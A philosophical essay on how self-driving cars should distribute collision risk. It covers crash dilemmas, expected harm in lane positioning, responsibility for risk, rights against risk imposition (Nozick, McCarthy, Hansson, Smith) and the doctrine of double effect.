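Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law. No real gas is ideal, but the law still describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. A dilemma likewise simplifies a situation to show whether a particular factor matters morally. To test the claim that only avoiding harm matters, Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider and saving the crowd. If only avoiding harm matters, the car must accelerate. Keeling thinks that it is permitted to brake, and therefore that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters. There is no obvious reason why this difference should stop mattering when the outcomes are uncertain.

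The framework of Geisslinger and colleagues would probably make the car brake too, but for an unrelated reason. It can estimate only collisions that involve the car itself, so the motorcycle's danger to the crowd would not affect the choice. A planner with better predictions would count the pedestrians' deaths and accelerate, unless its designers had added a rule against this. Designers are more likely to consider such a rule if they have thought about a case like Keeling's.

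Keeling also answers the claim that risk is a different kind of subject. In the standard theory, the car should choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

$$\sum_i cr(\omega_i)\,u(a(\omega_i))$$

Here *cr*(*ω*<sub>i</sub>) is the car's degree of belief that the world is in state *ω*<sub>i</sub>, for example that a pedestrian is about to step out, and *u* is the moral value of the action's outcome in that state. Dilemmas help to determine *u*, which the car needs whether or not it is certain of the state. This seems right for factors that occur both with and without risk, such as whether the car kills somebody or lets somebody die. It is less convincing for factors that arise only under risk, such as whether several people had an equal chance of escaping. Keeling could include that in *u*, but we can't learn how much weight it deserves from a thought experiment with certain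 outcomes.

One remedy is to include the uncertainty in the dilemma. Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* describes a bus that has swerved into the path of a self-driving car on a cliffside road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff with 31 people aboard. If the car drives into the cliff wall, the bus has a 99% chance of continuing safely, but the car's only occupant has a 10% chance of dying and, if they survive, a 50% chance of serious injury. Staying in the lane leads to about 28 expected deaths, and hitting the wall to fewer than 0.5. The occupant's interests still conflict with those of the people on the bus, even though neither choice has a certain outcome.

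Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues report that even Frances Kamm, who has written a great deal about the trolley problem, argued in a 2019 talk against treating these crashes as instances of it.

### Raising the probabilities

Raising the collision probabilities gradually turns the case of the cyclist and the lorry into a crash dilemma. The table shows the original probabilities multiplied by 100 and then by 10,000. In the last row, the car is certain to hit one or the other.

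| Stage | Keep left: hits cyclist / lorry | Keep right: hits cyclist / lorry | Expected harm, left | Expected harm, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pass | 0.001% / 0.006% | 0.004% / 0.001% | 0.000018 | 0.000026 |
| 100 times as likely | 0.1% / 0.6% | 0.4% / 0.1% | 0.0018 | 0.0026 |
| 10,000 times as likely | 10% / 60% | 40% / 10% | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Certain collision | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

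Keeping left does less expected harm in every row, so anyone who cares only about total harm has no reason to change sides. But the decision to pass should change early. Once the probabilities are more than two and a half times as high, both paths exceed a risk threshold of 3 in 100,000, and the car must wait behind the bicycle. It can reach the bottom row only if it can no longer wait, perhaps because its brakes have failed. A crash dilemma is therefore a choice between risks when safe options are no longer available.

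Even in the bottom row, a struck cyclist has a 40% chance of escaping serious injury, so it isn't quite a trolley case. If a collision were certain to injure the cyclist or the passenger seriously, both harms would be 1. In the third row, keeping right would then do less expected harm, 0.5 against 0.7. The choice would switch there, and in the first row too, because the passenger would be as vulnerable as the cyclist. In the bottom row, the options would tie at one serious injury each, leaving only the question of who should suffer it.

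Goodall thinks that a high probability of death should change the judgement. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.4 million in 2015, but nobody may kill a person by paying that sum, and most people wouldn't use the figure to decide whether to rescue trapped miners. Goodall suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. One person's 90% chance of dying could then count as worse than a 0.1% chance for each of 1,000 people, although the second option has slightly more expected deaths. On this view the judgement changes gradually, and no particular probability turns a risk into a dilemma. Geisslinger and colleagues report that the German ethics commission instead draws a line based on whether the victims' identities are already settled.

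The risk view is right that a car doesn't need a separate method for emergencies, and that a designer should ask how likely each collision is before ranking the options. But probabilities don't determine whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, or whether the passenger should take a risk to spare the cyclist.

### The statistical trolley

The case of the cyclist and the lorry closely follows one in a 2019 paper by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, which turns the trolley problem into a statistical thought experiment. Over many journeys, a slight bias in the car's lane position produces a pattern in who is harmed, even though, as Geisslinger and colleagues explain, the car doesn't decide to sacrifice one person for another.

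Suppose a fleet makes 100 million passes like the one in the first row of the table. If the cars keep left, about 600 cyclists and 1,200 passengers will suffer serious injuries. If they keep right, about 2,400 cyclists and 200 passengers will. Keeping right therefore injures about 1,800 more cyclists and 1,000 fewer passengers, even though the car touches nobody on almost every pass.

Regulators have dealt with a similar pattern before. The European Union banned bull bars, the metal frames that some drivers fit to the front of their vehicles, because they increase the danger to pedestrians and cyclists. It didn't have to show that any particular driver would hit anyone. Geisslinger and colleagues add that regulating how software makes decisions is much harder than banning hardware.

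An attempt to make driving safer for everyone can also shift risk from some road users to others. Goodall reads Google's 2014 patent on lane position this way. A car between a large lorry and a small car moves towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, lorry drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without anyone's consent. Similarly, a self-driving car that leaves a longer gap behind heavy vehicles may end up in more crashes with small, cheap cars, whose owners may well be poorer, even if its software has no information about income.

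The statistical version does lack the preset course of the original. The runaway tram is already heading for the five people, so diverting it seems different from leaving it alone. A car choosing its lane position has no such course, and keeping left is as much an action as keeping right. The distinction between doing and allowing harm, which matters greatly in Keeling's motorcyclist case, therefore gives little guidance here.

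### Dilemmas in regulation, and the case for braking

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who also criticised the Munich planner, defend the use of dilemmas in their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. Hölzer, who reviewed the book, describes one of their cases, in which an empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians. The only way to save them is to steer a tiny self-driving car carrying one passenger into the empty car's path. Paulo and Kirchmair think that a car may swerve to save a larger group, but that nobody may use the small car's passenger as a barrier. They want regulators to combine moral theory with public preferences, and to use human rights as a tie-breaker when the result is unclear.

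Hölzer welcomes much of this but objects that the book treats probabilities inconsistently. Paulo and Kirchmair set them aside when defending dilemmas, then tell regulators that "probabilities matter" without explaining how. A usable rule would have to specify how much danger a car may create for people in the next lane to prevent a probable death in its own. The book also recommends saving the greater number, although present systems can't always detect how many people are in front of them. Hölzer also suspects that Paulo and Kirchmair reversed a survey result. They report that 81.6% of participants wanted to save as many lives as possible even when they could choose equal treatment, but the study's supplementary data seem to show that this share chose equal treatment.

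Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, would have the car brake by default because a swerve creates dangers that the software can't estimate. It may endanger people the car hasn't detected, or take the car onto a surface where it loses control or rolls over. Davnall reaches a similar conclusion in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, arguing that tyres and brakes work best in a straight line. Geisslinger and colleagues reply that braking straight ahead may not be best when one obstacle is closer than the other. Braking also wouldn't save the five passengers from the oncoming lorry in Nyholm and Smids's example. It is probably the right default while cars are so poor at predicting the results of a swerve, but it is still a policy about who gets hurt, because it leaves the danger with the car's passengers and whoever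 is already in its path.

### Who should bear the risk?

Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that unavoidable risk should fall on the people responsible for creating it. In one case, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a lorry. The driver can only hit them or steer onto the footpath, where one man is walking. Kauppinen thinks the driver must not steer towards him, even to save three lives at the cost of one. In a second case, misleading signs send three marathon runners onto an open road that they reasonably believe is closed. Because they couldn't have known they were creating a danger, Kauppinen thinks the driver should minimise the harm by steering towards the lone pedestrian.

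A rival view protects people who are not yet involved in the danger, whoever caused it. It would spare the pedestrian in both cases. The German ethics guidelines make a related distinction between people who take part in generating traffic risks and those who don't. The rival view fits the common feeling that a car shouldn't steer into a bystander on the pavement, but it is hard to apply to lane position. The cyclist beside the lorry isn't involved in a crash during an ordinary pass but clearly is when a collision is certain. Designers would have to pick a probability, somewhere between the first and last rows of the table, at which involvement begins.

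Suppose a well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control through freak circumstances and can either hit a sunbather in a park or go into a ravine. Kauppinen thinks the car should direct more of the risk towards its user, who isn't to blame but chose an activity that foreseeably endangers others. Because the user's responsibility is slight, the software might hold a lottery, with a four-fifths chance of risking the user's life and a one-fifth chance of risking the sunbather's. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that such a user is merely unlucky, having done nothing that other users don't do. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but doesn't make it fair to shift the burden to somebody who took no part in the activity.

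If the same reasoning extends to ordinary passing, the car should keep left, which also minimises expected harm. If the lorry is fast enough, keeping right becomes less harmful overall, but Kauppinen's principle still favours the cyclist. The principle seems less fair when the passenger is a child who didn't choose the journey. It also requires the judgements about recklessness that make the Munich planner's responsibility term hard to apply. Kauppinen accepts that present and near-future cars can't make these judgements, and sees that as a reason to restrict automation where cars mix closely with people, to be weighed against the lives automation would save.

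Berkey argues that self-driving cars should spread the risks of the road as evenly as possible among everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. Reducing total injuries and deaths is such a reason and takes priority over equality, so Berkey's principle avoids the levelling down that the Munich planner permits. Another reason is that drivers and passengers impose far more danger than pedestrians and cyclists do, so they should probably bear more of the risk.

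Berkey rejects giving people in self-driving cars systematic priority over people in ordinary ones. If everyone could afford a self-driving car, Berkey would give some priority to those who chose one, because it endangers others less, but Berkey expects that for some time the users will mostly be richer people. Cheap robotaxi rides would weaken this argument. Berkey also thinks that no firm may be the first to sell a car that systematically prioritizes its occupants, but that once one firm has done so, its competitors are probably permitted to follow. Fairness would then depend on every firm's restraint, which is a good reason for regulators to set the rule.

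## When does exposing someone to a risk wrong them?

Suppose the car takes the path between the cyclist and the lorry that is riskier for the cyclist, and nobody gets hurt. Does the cyclist have a complaint? Nozick (1974) raised the general problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. If killing people violates their rights, how small a chance of killing them also does?

Nozick considers a cutoff rule, on which an act violates someone's rights once its expected harm to that person reaches a fixed value. That value is hard to choose. A natural choice is the smallest harm that violates a right when it is certain to happen. But in the natural-rights tradition, which holds that people have rights before any government grants them, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the cutoff could be no higher than a penny. US officials valued preventing a death at $9.4 million in 2015, and at that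 figure a one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody has an expected harm of about a penny. Even if the car keeps left, the cyclist's chance of a serious injury is 6,000 times as high.

Nozick also points out that trains and mines may be no less dangerous to a passer-by than a forced game of Russian roulette, if the gun has enough chambers. A society might allow trains because they are more valuable than the game. But someone must have the authority to decide what is valuable enough, and nobody has that authority in the state of nature, where Nozick's argument starts.

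### The paralysis problem

A right against every risk would forbid driving through a town or even cooking dinner, since a kitchen fire can spread next door. Holm (2016) calls this the paralysis problem in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*. Steigleder (2012) writes in *Risk and Rights* that people also have a right, within limits, to do things that put others at some risk. A ban on all risky actions would therefore infringe rights as well as protect them.

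A right against only actual harm permits too much, since a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone would have violated nobody's rights. Such a right is also a poor guide to action, because nobody can know before setting out whether the drive will violate someone's rights.

Holm examines two responses to the problem of paralysis. Rights theorists can set a threshold, which raises Nozick's question again, or they can say that rights sometimes give way and that whoever infringes one owes compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks paralysis seems to defeat a right against risk unless somebody can explain where the threshold lies.

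Two hypothetical drives help test the answers philosophers have given. Jones lives beside a road and never travels by car. One driver passes in the afternoon, sober, attentive and within the speed limit, while Jones is out walking. Another passes at night, when Jones is rarely outside, while reading messages on a phone. Each drive has a one-in-a-million chance of killing Jones. Most people would say that only the night driver does something wrong, but this judgment is hard to explain with a theory based solely on the probability of harm.

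### Thomson's stove

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a case in which she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. She claims that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove and that she ought not to have caused the death.

Zimmerman (2006), in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*, replies that the two claims can't both be true. Thomson caused the death by turning on the stove, so she could have avoided causing it only by leaving the stove off. Turning it on was permissible, so she had no obligation to leave it off. It is therefore false that she ought not to have caused the death.

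People can owe something for a harm without having acted wrongly. So the fact that the cook seems to owe the neighbour's family something that other people on the street don't still makes Thomson's pair of claims tempting, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

If the afternoon driver kills Jones, Thomson would presumably say that the drive was permissible but that the driver ought not to have caused the death. Her distinction is less useful for the night driver who misses Jones. Nobody has died, so the only question is whether the drive itself was permissible, and the stove case doesn't establish how much risk a permissible act may involve.

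### A right that can give way

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts a right against every risk of harm. This right does not forbid almost all action, because McCarthy denies that rights are absolute. Suppose someone falls ill and can survive only by taking some of an absent neighbour's medicine. Taking it is clearly permissible but still infringes the neighbour's property right, which explains why the patient must compensate the neighbour afterwards. McCarthy follows Thomson in holding that an infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder.

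The burden a risk imposes is its expected harm, and the greater that harm, the more good the act must do to be justified. The pleasure of an ordinary drive justifies a tiny risk. Speeding usually does too little good to be permissible, though speeding to hospital with a critically injured passenger may be. In normal circumstances, nothing justifies exposing a person to high levels of radiation without consent. Drivers should in principle ask people before putting them at risk, but McCarthy waives this requirement where asking would be too onerous, as asking every stranger along a road would be.

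One of McCarthy's examples of a clearly permissible act is a Sunday drive, taken purely for pleasure, that imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on somebody who lives near the road. The afternoon driver's trip is permissible for the same reason, but the night driver imposes exactly the same risk on Jones. McCarthy could reply that we should judge reading the message separately from the drive, since the reading creates nearly all the danger and does little good. This only partly helps, because if the pleasure of a Sunday drive can justify a one-in-a-million chance of killing Jones, so can the pleasure of an equally enjoyable message. McCarthy's account condemns most careless driving for being more dangerous than careful driving, and provides much less basis for objecting to carelessness itself. It also doesn't matter on this account that Jones never rides in a car, because the good that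 justifies the risk can go to anybody.

Critics object that a right against every risk trivialises rights. If the small risk from my neighbour making toast infringes my right, and wanting toast is enough to justify the infringement, then the right doesn't protect me from much. McCarthy replies that trivial infringements seem odd only because we still half believe that rights are absolute, and suspects that people don't take small risks seriously enough.

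McCarthy also argues against limiting the right not to be exposed to risk to high risks. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour has a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. If he pours it into a river, a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance. If only the neighbour's risk counts as high, using the river violates nobody's rights, even though the expected number of deaths is one, compared with 0.00001 for the pond.

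### Is the risk itself a harm?

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that being at risk is a harm in its own right. Steigleder explains that Finkelstein distinguishes "risk-harms" from "outcome-harms", so a person can suffer the first without the second. On this view, both drivers harm Jones even if Jones never finds out, and they do equal harm if the probability is the same. The view is attractive because the familiar right not to be harmed then covers risks without any addition. But the paralysis problem returns, because making toast now slightly harms the neighbours.

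The legal philosopher Stephen Perry denies that a risk is a harm. Steigleder illustrates the argument with a toxin that gives about 25% of the men who breathe it at work a severe respiratory disease. That figure describes the group and needn't be each man's own risk. Perhaps a quarter of the men have a trait that makes the toxin dangerous to them, and the others were never going to fall ill. We use the group figure because we don't know who has the trait. Someone who knew all the causes would know which men will fall ill, and would find no separate risk that harms any of them.

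A motion planner's estimate looks like this kind of number. If the planner estimates a 4-in-100,000 chance that a pass will hit the cyclist, the exact state of the road and the bicycle may already determine whether it will. Perry's argument depends on the world being deterministic at the scale of bicycles and lungs, which Perry thinks likely. Rowe (2021), in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, also rejects the idea that risk is a harm, whether probability means a degree of belief or something objective. The degree-of-belief reading seems hopeless for Finkelstein's view. If a risk is only somebody's degree of belief, a driver could harm Jones just by being misinformed about the brakes.

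In later work, Perry argues that putting someone at risk can infringe their rights even if it doesn't harm them. On this view, rights protect our basic interest in not being harmed, and that interest is important enough to give us a further interest in keeping it secure.

John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, locates the loss in a person's choices. To put people at risk is to take away some of their safe options. Imagine that someone hides a trap on one of two paths through a wood. A walker who happens to take the other path is unhurt and may never learn about the trap, but had one safe path instead of two. (Oberdiek at first agreed with Perry that this loss isn't a harm. Rowe cites a later work, from 2017, as holding that it can be.)

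How Oberdiek's account applies to the two drives depends on what "safe" means. If it means a low enough probability of harm, both drivers narrow Jones's options equally, and hardly at all. But "safe" could also depend on what would have happened if Jones had stepped into the road. In the afternoon, the attentive driver would probably have braked, while the night driver would have carried on reading. In this second sense, only the night driver takes away the option of crossing, however unlikely Jones was to use it. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, explains that Oberdiek's theory addresses why imposing a risk without a justification is wrong. Other principles are needed to determine which justifications are good enough.

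### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from much the same right as McCarthy but differs on when it can be overridden. Hansson thinks that weighing total benefits against total risks isn't enough, because a large gain for some people can then justify a danger to others. A polluting factory may be good for Sweden as a whole while its neighbours bear all the health risk and get only a small share of the money. Requiring every risk to benefit the person who bears it is too strict, because Jones, who gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive, could then veto it.

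Hansson therefore looks at the whole practice. Each driver accepts some danger from other people's driving in exchange for being allowed to drive. The exchange can also involve different kinds of risks and benefits. People may live beside a factory whose product they never buy but use goods from a distant factory whose neighbours buy from the first. It isn't enough that everybody gains something. Hansson imagines a society whose lower class does the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society, while the upper class lives in safety and does very well. He concludes that a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

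The afternoon drive plausibly meets this criterion, and the night drive doesn't, because a general permission to read at the wheel would make most people worse off. But the result depends on how we describe the system, since driving as people actually do it, including while using their phones, probably also works to most people's advantage. Hansson's criterion gives the intuitive answer only if we apply it to each practice separately. *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* (Burri 2019) offers a definition that suggests how to do that. It counts an activity as foreseeably risk-imposing if people may engage in it only while observing certain duties of care. On that definition, the permission to drive comes with a duty to watch the road.

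Jones is a harder case for Hansson than either driver. Lorries bring Jones's food, and an ambulance will come if Jones has a heart attack, so the system probably works to Jones's advantage. But Jones benefits less than a motorist does and endangers hardly anyone. An equitable system would probably owe Jones something more, such as slower traffic or safer crossings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a system may have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability, which would matter if Jones can't drive because of poor eyesight.

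Nozick had made a similar objection to the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, as if drawing on a common pool. Children killed by such risks never benefit from imposing them on others. The fact that every adult once faced the same danger as a child does little to answer this objection.

Driverless cars make it a little harder still to justify risk as an exchange. An empty robotaxi on its way to a customer endangers Jones but carries nobody who faces danger in return. Its operator has to offer something else, most obviously fewer crashes than human drivers would have.

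### Measuring risk by how abnormal the harm would be

In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith (2024) thinks earlier discussions wrongly assumed that probability is the only measure of risk. He compares making toast with playing Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour, using a gun picked at random from a huge set that contains a single bullet. With enough guns, the roulette is less likely to kill the neighbour than making toast, which could start a fire. It would still be permissible to stop the player by force, but not to smash a toaster to prevent a very unlikely fire.

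McCarthy explains a similar contrast by the player's intention to impose a risk, but Smith isn't persuaded. Suppose the player's own toaster is broken, and somebody offers a slice of toast in exchange for one pull of the trigger. This player wants only the toast, but is hardly any better than one who enjoys putting the neighbour in danger. Smith also rejects Nozick's explanation, that trains are valuable and roulette isn't, because making toast wouldn't become like roulette if few people owned toasters, and roulette wouldn't become acceptable if a society cherished it as a custom.

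Smith's own explanation is that a death from the toaster would need explaining, while a death from roulette wouldn't. The bullet has to be in some chamber, and the fatal one is as normal a place for it as any other, just as all lottery draws are equally normal, however unlikely. But if a toaster kills the neighbour, something must have gone wrong, perhaps because the wiring was faulty or the cook had left the house.

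To make this more precise, Smith ranks possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might go, by how normal they are. The most normal worlds have rank 0. The abnormality of a harm *H*, given an action *A*, is

$$\min_{w\in A\cap H} r(w)\;-\;\min_{w\in A} r(w)$$

where *r*(*w*) is the rank of world *w*. The first term is the rank of the most normal world in which the action does the harm, and the second is the rank of the most normal world in which somebody performs the action at all. For Russian roulette the difference is 0, however many guns there are. For toast it is large. Smith proposes that people have a right against actions for which this number falls below some threshold. A low number means a high "normic" risk, as Smith calls it. Smith regards probability as a legitimate measure of risk too, but not as the measure that this right depends on.

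Nozick speculated in a footnote that a satisfactory theory might use something other than probability, and so might forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. He knew of no good theory of that kind, but Smith's account is a serious candidate.

This account separates the two drives more cleanly than its rivals. If the afternoon driver kills Jones, people will ask what went wrong, and the answer may be that the brakes failed or that Jones slipped off the kerb. If the night driver kills Jones, there is less to explain, since Jones was crossing and the driver wasn't looking. Jones's presence was unlikely but not strange. On this account, Jones also has the same rights whether or not Jones ever rides in a car. Non-drivers therefore have firm protection against careless driving but no grounds to complain about careful driving, however unequal the benefits.

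Smith's verdicts depend on the details of the case. In a variant of the river case, high fences and penalties for trespassing keep people away from the water. Anyone the chemical harms must have got past the fence, so dumping it may infringe nobody's rights even if the probabilities are unchanged. Similarly, a driver who reads messages on a fenced motorway may infringe no pedestrian's rights, though other motorists would have grounds for complaint. The verdicts also depend on how the act is described. A death is an abnormal result of driving home, but a fairly normal result of driving home without looking at the road. Smith admits that a complete theory would need a principled way to choose the description, and doesn't offer one.

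### Normalcy and the motion planner

The Munich planner can't apply Smith's test with the information it has, because it counts a 1 in 100,000 chance of collision the same whether that chance comes from ordinary wobbling or a possible burst tyre.

A planner's choice of path can therefore depend on which of the two measures it uses. Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist in two ways. A wide pass hits the cyclist 2 times in 100,000, but only when something breaks, such as a tyre or the steering. A tight pass hits the cyclist once in 100,000 times, when an ordinary wobble comes at the wrong moment. The harm to a struck cyclist is 0.6 either way. A planner that minimises expected harm chooses the tight pass, because its expected harm is 0.6 per 100,000 passes, compared with 1.2 for the wide pass. On Smith's account, the tight pass is like Russian roulette with a great many chambers, while the wide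 pass may infringe no right.

Over 100 million passes, the wide pass would seriously injure about 1,200 cyclists and the tight one about 600. Six hundred more serious injuries is a lot to accept for the sake of respecting a right, and many cyclists would gladly waive it. Smith leaves some room to agree with them, allowing in the discussion of the river that infringements of rights may not be the decisive factor in comparing two options. Smith also mentions that the right against normic risk could be combined with a second right against high probabilities of harm, but that would help here only if the threshold fell between 1 and 2 in 100,000. The conflict won't arise in most traffic, because passing close enough to hit a cyclist who wobbles is usually also more likely to end in a collision.

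The same problem could arise less obviously where people are rare. If past data show that hardly anyone crosses a certain road at night, a planner that uses the data to hold risk constant can drive faster there. Unlike the night driver, the car still monitors the road. But if it goes too fast to stop for someone who steps out, it too has relied on people being unlikely to be there.

Safe-distance rules such as responsibility-sensitive safety come closer to Smith's test. If everybody follows them, there should be no collisions, so any collision can be explained by a broken rule or a failure. The Munich planner's responsibility term also uses this kind of boundary, the area that each road user can physically and legally reach. An engineer who accepted Smith's view would find such boundaries more useful than a more accurate probability.

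### When no harm follows

Suppose Jones sleeps through the night and the driver with the phone gets home safely. If people have a right only against actual harm, the driver has not infringed it. Thomson can still criticise the drive if it was too dangerous to be permissible, but she cannot criticise the driver for causing a death. Finkelstein would say the driver has harmed Jones, while Perry would say the driver has not, but may have infringed Jones's rights. For Oberdiek, as the review on Jotwell points out, the lack of an injury should make no difference to whether imposing the risk was wrong. It also makes no difference for Hansson, who asks whether the exposure was part of a fair system, or for Smith, who asks what could normally have resulted from it.

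McCarthy also holds that luck can't change whether the drive was permissible, and that even the afternoon driver has infringed Jones's right. Infringing a right normally creates a duty to compensate, but it seems absurd for a driver to pay a pedestrian for an uneventful drive.

McCarthy answers that a promise can be compensation. The driver could pay Jones a small sum for every drive, or could be bound to compensate Jones in full for any injury and otherwise pay nothing. If the compensation really is full, Jones ends up no worse off whatever happens, so the guarantee already makes up for the risk. The guarantee is also much easier to administer. With a one-in-10,000 risk, paying for every exposure means 10,000 times as many payments as paying only for injuries. It also requires someone to work out the probability each time, which is unnecessary when paying only for injuries.

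The guarantee of compensation is less convincing when the harm is death. Nozick suggests that if nothing can compensate for a death, the next best policy may be to pay everyone who is exposed to the risk. Alternatively, people could sell in advance the right to any payment for their own deaths, and so benefit while alive.

Automated cars weaken one of McCarthy's practical objections to compensating people for exposing them to risk. The Munich planner already estimates the risk to each person nearby, so an operator could in principle add up what it owed. If a death is valued at $9.4 million, the operator would owe $9.40 for a drive with a one-in-a-million chance of killing Jones. The law currently requires no such payment. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (Ronen, not Stephen) object that people exposed to unreasonable risks have no redress unless the harm occurs. They would let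 those people seek injunctions or damages based on the risk before anyone is hurt.

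## Does intention matter when the harm is only probable?

Throwing a brick at somebody seems a different kind of wrong from throwing one carelessly, even when the danger is the same. The best-known attempt to explain why is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas argued that people may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need.

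### The conditions of double effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. An act with a good effect and a bad one is permissible if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
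4. The agent has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The standard illustration is a pair of bombers. In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan 2009), both pilots fight on the just side of a war and drop the same bombs on a military facility, destroying it and the children's hospital next door. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and knows the children will die. The terror bomber attacks the facility only because the explosion will be large enough to destroy the hospital, and hopes the deaths will frighten the enemy government into surrendering. The tactical bomber meets the second and third conditions, and also the fourth if the military gain is large enough. The terror bomber fails the second and third because the children's deaths are the means to victory.

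Good intentions aren't enough to justify causing harm. A doctor who treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine can't justify the death by calling it a side effect, because the harm is far out of proportion to the good. Plausible versions of the doctrine of double effect also require agents to keep side effects as small as they can. The political philosopher Michael Walzer added that agents must be willing to accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to spare other people.

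When a self-driving car passes between a cyclist and a lorry, hurting somebody is normally neither the goal nor the means, whichever position the car takes between them. The decision therefore depends on proportionality and the duty to keep harm small. Walzer's addition gives the passenger a reason to accept the greater risk of keeping left, or to wait behind the bicycle.

In traditional Catholic thought, the ban on intentionally killing an innocent person is absolute. Many secular thinkers who also give weight to intention hold only that an intended harm needs a much stronger justification than the same harm caused as a side effect.

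### How finely can an agent separate the harm from the means?

The terror bomber can try to escape the doctrine by describing the plan more precisely. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. If they came back to life the day after the surrender, the plan would still have worked. Perhaps the bomber intends only the appearance of death, and the actual deaths are a side effect.

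Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote a similar case from Philippa Foot. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people trapped behind him will drown unless they blast him out with dynamite. They might say they didn't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot thought defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but would find it hard to say where the line is.

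The usual reply is that death is so close to what these agents strictly intend that it counts as intended. But there is no agreed measure of closeness, and a loose one would count too many harms as intended. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, imagines someone whose only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower. Followers of Aquinas want to say that the defender can intend only to stop the attacker. But killing the attacker seems about as close to stopping the attack as killing civilians is to making them look dead, so a rule that condemns the terror bomber is likely to condemn the defender too.

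Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the problem by asking how the agent involves the victims. In "direct agency", harm comes to people at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something, and their involvement serves the agent's purpose. Terror bombing is direct agency because the bomber needs civilians to be under the bombs, whether or not their deaths are strictly intended. The tactical bomber does not need them, since the raid would go just as well if the hospital were empty. Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify because it presumes that the victims are available for the agent's purposes.

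Fischer and colleagues reply with a case in which Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library without Sam there. Jack lies to Sam about music at a coffeehouse to get him to leave, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Sam's absence served Jack's purpose and led to harm, so Quinn's definition puts Jack in the same category as the terror bomber. Quinn could require the harm to come from exactly the part of the victim's involvement that helps the agent. That would excuse Jack, but it would arguably also excuse the terror bomber, who benefits only from the civilians appearing to be dead, so the problem of closeness returns.

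*Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) keeps Quinn's distinction but applies it to harm that the agent foresees. This resolves the case of Jack, who had no idea that Sam would die. It is less clear how the distinction applies to someone who foresees only a chance of harm.

### A 1% chance of killing Jones

Suppose an assassin fires at Jones from so far away that the shot has only a 1% chance of killing. The assassin bears Jones no malice but wants to use Jones's organs to save five patients who will otherwise die. Now suppose a driver is rushing an injured passenger to hospital through thick fog. The drive has a 1% chance of killing Jones, who is walking along the road, and raises the passenger's chance of survival by five percentage points. On average, each act kills 0.01 people and saves 0.05. A planner that compared only expected harms and benefits would rate the acts equally, but few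 people would defend the shot, while the drive may well be permissible.

The assassin intends Jones's death despite the long odds, because it is the means of saving the patients. If the shot misses, the plan has failed. McMahan (1994) makes the same point with a much smaller risk. Somebody asks a wealthy uncle to run out in the rain and close his car windows, ignoring a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him. In a second version, the person asking is the uncle's heir and hopes that lightning will kill him. The risk is identical, but in the second version the uncle's death is part of the plan. McMahan says that if lightning does strike, the heir's intention has been fulfilled, however improbably.

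Davies, in *Killing People Intentionally, by Chance*, is stricter about when a lucky result counts as intentional. In one example, Brown spins the barrel of a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers, aims at Smith and pulls the trigger. Because Brown has no control over whether the gun fires, Davies thinks the killing is intentional only if Brown had a general intention to kill Smith by any suitable method. If Brown wanted Smith to die only in this game of chance, Brown intended only to attempt the killing.

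The assassin probably does have the general intention, and would fire again after a miss. With 100 such shots, the chance of killing Jones rises to about 63%. Even without that intention, the assassin aims at Jones's death when deciding to shoot, which is enough for the doctrine to apply, whether or not a lucky hit counts as an intentional killing.

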